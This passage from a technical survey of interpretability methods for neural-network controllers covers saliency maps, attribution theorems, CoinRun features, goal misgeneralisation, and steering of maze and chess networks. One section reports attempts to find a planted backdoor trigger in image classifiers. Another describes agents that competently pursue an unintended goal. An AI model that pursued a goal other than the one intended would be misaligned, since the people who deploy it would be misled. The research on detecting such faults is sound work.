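Saliency maps are also harder to interpret when the network has a memory. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the latest frame, but their networks also retained information from earlier ones. In Pong, the map showed almost no sensitivity to anything except the network's own paddle, not even to the ball. They inferred that the network was exploiting the predictable movements of its opponent and the ball. That may be right, but a network that remembers the ball's course would also be insensitive to a blur in a single frame. In a preliminary test, they shrank the memory's contents by 1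 per cent and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but noted that the network might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects instead, by painting over them in the background colour. An object's score was how far this lowered the points the network predicted for its chosen action, so a positive score means the object raised the prediction and a negative score means it lowered it. Viewers still had trouble with these maps, although they look easier to understand. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

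### PilotNet's maps and the test that supported them

PilotNet is a lane-keeping network that NVIDIA trained to imitate human drivers. Five convolutional layers process the camera image, and three fully connected layers convert the result into a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues wanted to know which objects determined that command.

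Their maps use activations instead of gradients. In each convolutional layer, the method averages the activations across channels to get one map. It enlarges the last layer's map to the size of the one before and multiplies the two. It then enlarges the product and multiplies it by the next map down, and so on until the map is the size of the image. A region stays bright only if every layer responds to it.

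The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. Where the road had no markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data contained no such vehicle. A nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing was not highlighted.

However, this calculation does not use the steering command or the last three layers. Replacing the weights of those layers with random numbers would make the car leave the road but would not change the maps. On their own, the maps show where the convolutional layers are active, which is closer to what the network encodes than to what it uses.

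Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the maps by altering the images. They divided each image into a salient part, where the map exceeded a threshold, and the background. They widened the salient part by 30 pixels, because units in the later layers respond to large areas. Then they shifted one part sideways, with the other left in place, and recorded the steering command. Across 200 images, shifting the salient part changed the median command almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background changed it much less.

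This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together control PilotNet's steering, but weaker evidence for the method of finding them. The study reports no fair comparison, which would have shifted regions of equal size chosen in a simpler way, such as everything near a strong edge. The test also moved all the salient objects together, so it cannot separate the effect of the lane markings from that of the parked cars. To test whether PilotNet follows parked cars, an engineer would need to move the cars alone.

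### A planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues also tried their method on networks whose weakness they already knew. They added a few pixels encoding an expert player's move to the top of each game frame, then trained networks to predict that move. For comparison, they trained other networks on frames in which the extra pixels were random.

After 3 million frames, both kinds of network scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The maps highlighted the hint pixels for networks with real hints and the game itself for the others. This resembles the copycat problem, in which a driving network relies on its previous command. Here, a map revealed the misleading cue before it caused a failure.

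The maps also helped non-experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When asked which network had the more robust strategy, 35.5 per cent of the students chose the one without real hints. That share rose to 58.1 per cent after they watched the same videos with saliency maps.

The team then examined networks that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed some of them responding to the corridors but not to the ghosts they should have avoided. This led the researchers to check the training rewards, where they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The missing penalty was a plausible fault in the training, but they did not report retraining the network with one to confirm it.

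The hint was an easy case for a saliency map because it was always in the same place, it completely determined the right answer, and the researchers knew where to look. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that it was also the only case in which the study could check a map against a known truth. The study could not check the accounts of how strong networks aim in Space Invaders or dig tunnels in Breakout in this way.

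### Do explanations based on the maps survive a test?

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing networks. It reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that cited the maps as evidence. In every claim, researchers treated a bright region as something the network was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the network's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

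Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such a claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the network has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state, and drew gradient, blur and object maps for each claim.

Strong players of Breakout dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces above the wall and scores quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and researchers had concluded that the networks learn to aim for it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel's saliency weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original saliency pattern, and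 neither did mirroring the scene.

The result counts against the claim that the network aims at tunnels wherever they are. The network may instead have learned to use tunnels only where it normally digs them. The experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went, so it did not test aiming directly.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. One explanation was that the network used the score to track its progress and choose its next direction. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000.

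All four changes affected the number of points the network earned, typically because it died early, and the erratic displays clearly made it play worse. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in normal games. Atrey and colleagues compared the change in points with the change in saliency over the first 1,000 steps. For the object maps, the correlations were 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random numbers, 0.119 for the countdown and 0.041 for the frozen score. The main text describes all but one of these as statistically insignificant, but by the p-values in the appendix, all but the correlation for the frozen score are significant. The correlations are weak in either case, as even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

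Changing the score display changed how the network played, so the maps had highlighted something the network used. They did not show how it used the score or which changes would do the most harm. An engineer could have used the maps to decide to test the display, but not to predict the results.

In Amidar, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player during normal play. Enemies had seemed to become more salient as they came near the player, which suggested that the network had learned to detect nearby enemies and avoid them. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between saliency and distance for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

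The blur maps show why the researchers needed to move the enemies. During normal play, closer enemies had higher scores in these maps, and the correlation between distance and score was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. After the researchers moved the enemies themselves, only one enemy still had a significant correlation (−0.126). Something in the game other than distance must have produced most of the original pattern, perhaps the places where the player and the enemies tend to meet.

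### Changing pixels and changing the scene

Perturbation maps come from interventions on the image, while Atrey and colleagues tested such maps by intervening on the game's state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. The game draws the image from that state, and the network chooses an action from the image. Blurring a region changes the image but leaves the state alone, and usually produces an image that the game could never draw. The network has not been trained on such images, so its response to them may reveal little about how it plays.

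Moving the bricks changes the game's state, and the game then draws a complete and consistent new image. Only this kind of change tests a claim about a concept such as bricks or enemies, because one concept can correspond to many arrangements of pixels. Similarly, if blurring the car ahead changes a driving network's output, the network is sensitive to those pixels. To find out whether it responds to the car's distance, an engineer has to move the car, which changes its size, position and shadow in the image together.

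Changes to the scene also need care, because they can unintentionally alter something else that matters. Atrey and colleagues warn about these "fat-hand" interventions. Moving the player in a game, for example, also changes its distance to every enemy. Moving the sun to remove a shadow from a runway would also change the brightness of the whole image. Fremont and colleagues avoided this in their study of TaxiNet by switching off the simulator's shadows without moving the sun.

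Engineers may be able to change the scene in a simulator, but they can't in a recording of a real road. Atrey and colleagues suggest that editing the pixels by hand can sometimes produce the same image as changing the underlying state, though with more effort.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied two tests to image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a lot. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should change too.

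Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient of the output with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its sharp, convincing maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a network.

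With random weights, integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the picture itself when the baseline is black. Road edges are among the strongest lines in a driving network's input images, so a map that traces them may look sensible whatever the network has learned.

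Defenders of the methods replied that the tests are less decisive than they seem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task confounds the comparison between trained and untrained networks, because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on. If the object to recognise is also the most prominent thing in the picture, the two networks' maps may look alike for that reason.

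Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. Adebayo and colleagues had treated a large change in the map as a good sign, but a map of random noise changes completely every time and so passes their test easily. Gradients of large networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps did well on the test.

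The other objection concerns the layers that the test does not randomise. A network with random late layers can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained early layers and g is the random late ones. If φ does not respond to some part of the image, such as a smooth lake, then g cannot respond to it either. An accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, so we should expect some similarity between the two maps. In some networks, connections that skip layers also keep the output almost unchanged when a layer is randomised.

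Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by covering up the highest-scoring regions and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues also cite evidence that integrated gradients pass the randomisation test if the scores keep their signs.

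The defenders do not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. Their objections weaken the randomisation test as a way to rank methods, but a map that stays the same when every weight is randomised still cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. PilotNet's maps would change if the convolutional weights changed, but a fault confined to the last three layers would not affect the maps.

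### Searching for a planted trigger

The most direct way to test saliency maps is to give a network a known fault and check whether the maps reveal it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) did this with two image classifiers trained to give a wrong answer whenever a particular small patch appeared in the image. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods, ten based on gradients and six on perturbations, to 100 images containing a patch. For each map, they measured the correlation between the scores and the patch's true position, and they included an edge detector for comparison.

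Only occlusion, of the 16 methods, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in the output. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion closely resembles the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, so the result gives some support to their choice.

The scoring was strict, because a classifier may recognise a patch from one corner, and an accurate map would then highlight only that corner and score badly. But the test was easier than most real searches in one way, because the researchers already had images that triggered the fault. Occlusion also has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together. Such sets are common in driving. For example, two lane markings may each be enough to keep the car on course, in which case covering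 only one would change very little.

### The impossibility theorem

Some of these failures might be specific to particular methods, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one large class of methods has a limit that no refinement within the class can remove. The class contains every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

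The brake example shows how the problem arises. Compare the original controller with a second one:

A: brake = max(0, 1 − 0.05d)

B: brake = max(0, 1 − d/30)

Controllers A and B both brake fully when the gap is 0 metres and not at all when it is 30. For a gap of 30 metres and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the gap's score to be −1 for both. If the gap shrinks to 25 metres, A still does not brake, but B brakes at about 17 per cent of full strength. An engineer who has only the score cannot tell which controller the car uses.

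The general proof extends this idea to any behaviour near the current input and any score. A complete and linear score also depends on what the network does at the baseline, so one can adjust the network's behaviour far from the current input to produce the chosen score without changing its behaviour nearby. Two networks can therefore have the same score for an input and respond to it in opposite ways.

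The theorem expresses this as a limit on any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours from the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each and so reaches the limit without looking at the network.

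The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of inputs in question, such as 0 metres when the range is 25 to 35 metres. Second, the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks whose units replace negative sums with zero satisfy the second assumption unless they are very small.

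The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might still do better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the five datasets of ordinary numbers, but no method beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image results may understate how informative saliency maps are, because the researchers tested single pixels, whereas people look at whole regions of a map.

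The theorem does not apply to linear controllers, whose behaviour the scores determine exactly. It also does not apply to sufficiently small changes in an input, for which the plain gradient is reliable and which are all it was designed to handle. Blur scores fall outside the theorem too, because they do not add up to a difference in output, but that does not guarantee that they work.

The most reliable way to avoid this problem is to run the network many times with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. For a cruise controller with three inputs, an engineer can compute the braking over the whole range of gaps and speeds. A camera image has too many possible combinations of pixel values to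 test this way, so someone has to choose which changes to try.

Correlated inputs can also make a saliency map's ranking unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two inputs are strongly correlated and matter equally, saliency maps of networks that perform equally well can rank them in opposite orders. Gap and speed are correlated in steady traffic, so an engineer who trained the same cruise controller twice might find that gap ranks first in one network and speed in the other. In simulations with two equally important inputs, the order flipped in about half the cases. The ranking is stable only if one input has a sufficiently larger effect than the other.

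### Recent ways of checking a map

Researchers still disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a saliency map. In a common test, they delete the highest-scoring pixels and record how quickly the output changes. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the result depends on how many pixels are removed at a time, what replaces them, and which output is tracked, so two teams could test the same maps and reach different conclusions. Deleting pixels also produces unnatural images, a weakness the maps themselves share.

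Maier and colleagues propose a different standard, which is to compare attributions with a known mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can flow through it and every step from the joystick to the screen is known. Their version matched the original emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. So far they have shown only that such comparisons are feasible. The known mechanism is also the console's, so a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a network that plays the games.

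Other recent work checks individual explanations instead of the method that produces them. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that tests a statement about a controller's decision by running the controller on an edited state. For example, to test the statement that the controller would have braked at a gap of 20 metres, the system sets the gap to 20 metres and checks whether the controller brakes. According to the paper, a successful edit proves that this change alters the decision, but not that it is the only cause or that the same rule holds in other situations.

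Saliency maps can also be useful in bulk, when little depends on any single map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to track how the inputs that matter to a network change during training. It describes an earlier study in which the maps of game-playing networks gradually came to resemble records of where human players look, as the networks' play improved. This is still a correlation, but an engineer could inspect a training run if its maps suddenly departed from the usual trend.

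Most of these checks examine one decision at a time, but a controller's failures develop over many decisions. In the earlier cruise-control example, four identical commands in a row made it impossible to keep a safe distance. The gap differed by only a metre from one command to the next, so maps for the four moments could look almost the same, and none would show that the fourth was the last chance to brake. Of the experiments described here, the changes to the Amidar score came closest to testing a whole run, because the researchers let the network keep playing and counted its points.

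A saliency map that highlighted the plane's shadow might have led Fremont and colleagues to suspect sooner that the shadow was causing TaxiNet's afternoon failures. They would still have needed the runs without shadows to confirm it, and neither the map nor the runs would have shown the units through which the shadow affected the steering.

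## Can attribution be applied to hidden units instead of pixels?

To find which units carry the influence of a shadow or an obstacle, engineers can treat a hidden layer as the input and score its units. A layer may have thousands of unlabelled activations, so the engineers must then group the scored units and work out what each group responds to.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies attribution to the hidden units of a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network has no memory and receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time. One output, the policy, gives a probability for each action, and the next action is drawn at random from these probabilities. The other output, the value, estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with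 a small discount for delay. Training uses the value to judge actions, but the trained network does not use it to choose them.

### Scoring a hidden layer

Any layer divides the network into two parts. The first part, A, turns the image x into the layer's activations, and the second part, F, turns those activations into the value, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the second part, with a baseline at which every activation is zero:

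attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The method averages the gradient along the path from the baseline, as it does for pixels, but then multiplies each unit's average by that unit's activation. This gives every channel a score at every position in the image, and the scores add up to V(x) − F(0).

Suppose a layer has only a coin unit with activation c and a saw unit with activation s, and

value = 0.9 + 0.05c − 0.2 × max(0, s − 1)

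For an image with c = 1 and s = 2, the value is 0.75, compared with 0.9 at the baseline. The coin unit's gradient is always 0.05, so its score is 0.05. The saw unit's gradient is zero for the first half of the path and −0.2 for the second, so it averages −0.1, and multiplying by s = 2 gives a score of −0.2. The two scores add up to −0.15, the whole difference from the baseline. Multiplying the saw unit's final gradient by its activation would have given −0.4, twice its real effect.

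The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to these scores too, because the method is still complete and linear. An engineer cannot tell from a score of −0.2 how the value would respond if the saw unit's activation changed slightly.

### Grouping the channels and naming the features

Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand images from the game and arranged them in a table, M, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates M as a product WH of two smaller tables without negative numbers. Each row of H is a feature, a weighted mix of channels, and W records how strongly each feature occurs at each position. Since attributions can be negative, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of M.

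Grouping attributions instead of activations also takes into account whether a channel affects the value. In practice, each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation mostly picked out the most relevant channels.

The researchers named each feature by looking at the patches of the game images that activated it most. They used four features for the third of the network's five convolutional layers and labelled them "saw", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right" (the agent is the player's figure). The labels are only partly accurate. For example, the coin feature also responded to a square in the top left corner of the screen that turns white when the agent runs right at full speed.

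Another common way to find what a unit responds to is to start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the unit is highly active. For this network, this method produced only clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects from a few telltale pixels, a shortcut that works on game images but behaves unpredictably on others.

Features in the other layers were much harder to name. The researchers had also designed the network to be easier to interpret, and using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. This concentrated object detection in one layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a game with locks and keys, used a similarly reduced network. Engineers inspecting an existing controller may find its features spread over many layers.

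### Failed runs and blinded networks

The trained network failed about 1 in 200 levels, and Hilton and colleagues examined some of these failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a saw while the figure was in mid-air. The network steered too far to the right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the figure was about to land on dropped out of view. Both cases suggest a problem with the architecture, since a network without memory cannot take account of an object it can no longer see. Unlucky random draws of actions also often contributed. The researchers did not rerun these levels with the hidden objects visible, so the explanations are plausible but untested.

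They also looked for moments when the value was wrong. It once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the figure itself, crouching against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. Both errors were too brief to affect the figure's behaviour. A pixel map could have highlighted the same shapes, but it could not have shown that they activated the coin and saw features.

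To test the labels, the researchers made the network "blind" to a feature by editing its weights. If v is the feature's direction in activation space, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v. Building P into the next layer's weights stops that layer from receiving the feature. Because each feature was nearly a single channel, this is close to deleting the channel's outgoing weights. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by what the figure hit.

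| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made collisions with saws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other failures. Removing the enemy feature left collisions with saws unchanged, so the damage was specific to each feature. Collisions with right-moving enemies probably rose because enemies can turn around. These results are good evidence that the network uses both features roughly as their labels suggest.

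For the last row, the researchers made the saws invisible in the game, and the original network hit them in 32.2 per cent of levels. Removing the saw feature produced only about 39 per cent of the increase in collisions that invisible saws caused, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. Repeated edits raised this to about 50 per cent before they began to harm other abilities. Both edits also made the network worse at the game, and Hilton and colleagues left open whether such edits could improve a network.

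### Do interpretable features need varied training levels?

CoinRun's generator varies where objects appear, but it draws them from a small set of pictures and moves them by a few simple rules. The layer that detects objects was also the only one whose features were easy to name. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features for one aspect of its task, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that aspect. They reason that a network that can memorise its training levels gains nothing from features that also work on other levels.

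They tested the hypothesis by training networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
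| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Networks trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9 per cent of them. One such network's value estimate rose smoothly during a run, which suggests that it had memorised the time remaining. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

The trend is clear, but the judgements behind it were subjective. Judgements for networks trained on 100 levels ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, a controller trained on narrow data will be more likely to fail in new conditions and harder to inspect.

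### The moved coin

The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The figure still avoided obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the network remains competent but acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded. They saw the same behaviour in the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, although they tested it in a slightly different version of the game.

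A network can also collect a moved coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. According to the paper, the small difference could plausibly have come only from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. Without the baseline, the 59.1 per cent figure might have suggested that the network was partly seeking the coin.

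Langosco and colleagues then examined the network's two outputs separately. Across 950 images, the value was much higher near the end of the level but did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. Gradient maps of the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat.

They also made the end wall passable. The value was highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. Neither the policy nor the value had learned to depend on the coin. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value depended on being at the wall.

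A high attribution to the coin feature would not have revealed this, because it shows that the feature raised the value in a particular image, while the policy determines the actions. Computing attributions for the policy's outputs instead would have addressed that problem, but the coin and the end wall would still have always appeared together in training. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three would give the same values on every training level.

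Attribution can help distinguish such networks on those levels, but it does not show what they would do if the coin were elsewhere. In ordinary levels, the coin never appears in the left half of the image, so attribution has no coin to score there. When Langosco's team repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, they found several features that mixed coins with other things, but none that clearly detected coins regardless of their surroundings.

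Removing the coin feature might have given an earlier warning. If the edited network had still finished ordinary levels, engineers would have had reason to doubt that it was heading for the coin. But the network might have detected the coin in some other way, as it did with saws. Moving the coin directly tests whether the network is heading for it, and does not require finding a feature first.

Separately trained networks may also differ in what they encode. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that the internal state of their CoinRun network did not seem to represent the coin at all.

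Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the resulting network could handle coins anywhere in the level.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one trained only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork in the path to the cheese, predicted where it would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared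 with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

Mini and colleagues found cheese-tracking channels without using attribution. They moved the cheese and looked at a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. In 11 channels, they could see a spot of high activation that followed the cheese.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

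A second test gave weaker results. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the cheese positions differed and by 0.88 per cent when they matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. By this measure, much of the channels' effect did not depend on where the cheese was, although the average may obscure large changes at a few important squares.

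The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would have about a 3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, although it could recover from one.

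Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that parts of the network outside the 11 channels also track the cheese.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector might have corrected the network's fault of sometimes ignoring the cheese, but it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner had an effect only when added.

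### Testing plans in Sokoban

Coins and cheese are visible in the image, but a plan concerns actions the network has not yet taken. Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues probed their network for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept also has a "never" class. They chose probing over saliency maps partly because the maps can depend on subjective interpretation.

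A probe has a vector for each class, and adding a class's vector to the activations at a square should change the network's plan there. Bush and colleagues tested this on levels they designed with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

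For the player's route, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. For a box's route, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors. Some random vectors evidently redirected the network too, so a single successful redirection would have been weak evidence for the label.

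Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of a similar network from its channels without using probes. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the network will push a box to the right. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand, classed 59 as holding parts of a path, and could not label 21 of the others.

They then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Some of this difference could be due to there being more path channels, so they also tried erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

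Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the plan but does not cause it, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. Their results support this more clearly for the player than for the boxes. Editing the channels for the player's movement produced the intended action in 53.2 per cent of cases, against 20.7 per cent for the probe. For the boxes, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent, a difference within the margins of error.

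The channels also made the weights easier to understand. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative activations at walls stop the extension. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. Although this was only one level, an edit based on named components extended what the network could do.

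Sokoban is an unusually easy case because each layer's grid matches the board square for square. A driving network's layers match the camera image, and the same piece of road moves across that image as the car approaches.

### When a network computes the right move but plays another

Even a plan that the network uses may not decide its action. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In puzzles, they replaced the network's activations one square at a time with those from an altered position. The choice of current move was unusually sensitive to replacements at the square where the player would move two turns later, after the opponent's reply.

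Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They switched off the contributions of the later layers to see which move the network would choose at each depth. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and disrupting it made the correct move less likely.

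The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, according to standard measures of concepts such as king safety and threats. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network at its second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong by favouring safe moves. Steering in random directions helped far less.

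With the same steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 and lost 129 it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so the steering did more than restore moves that later layers had replaced. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, and Sandmann and colleagues did not show that the steered network would play better in ordinary games.

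In 63.4 per cent of the overruled puzzles, the correct move was still the first choice just before the last feed-forward layer, the final step before the output head. An engineer should therefore look for the fault in that layer. Examining only the look-ahead would not have revealed it, because the look-ahead was working normally.

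## Can labelled examples tie a concept to units or layers?

The CoinRun study found the important channels first and named them afterwards. An engineer who already suspects a concept, such as a shadow on the runway, can start with the concept instead. She collects images with and without the shadow, records the network's activations for each, and looks for a unit, rule or direction that separates the two groups.

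### Concept directions

A layer with two units places every image at a point on a plane, with one unit's activation on each axis. A layer with 500 units does the same in 500 dimensions. If most images with the concept lie on one side of a straight boundary, a linear classifier can find that boundary. The concept direction, or concept activation vector, is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the images with the concept.

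Ordinary probing stops at the classifier. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) also asks how the output would respond if the activations moved slightly in the concept direction. If a(x) is the layer's activations for image x, F the rest of the network and v the concept direction, this sensitivity is

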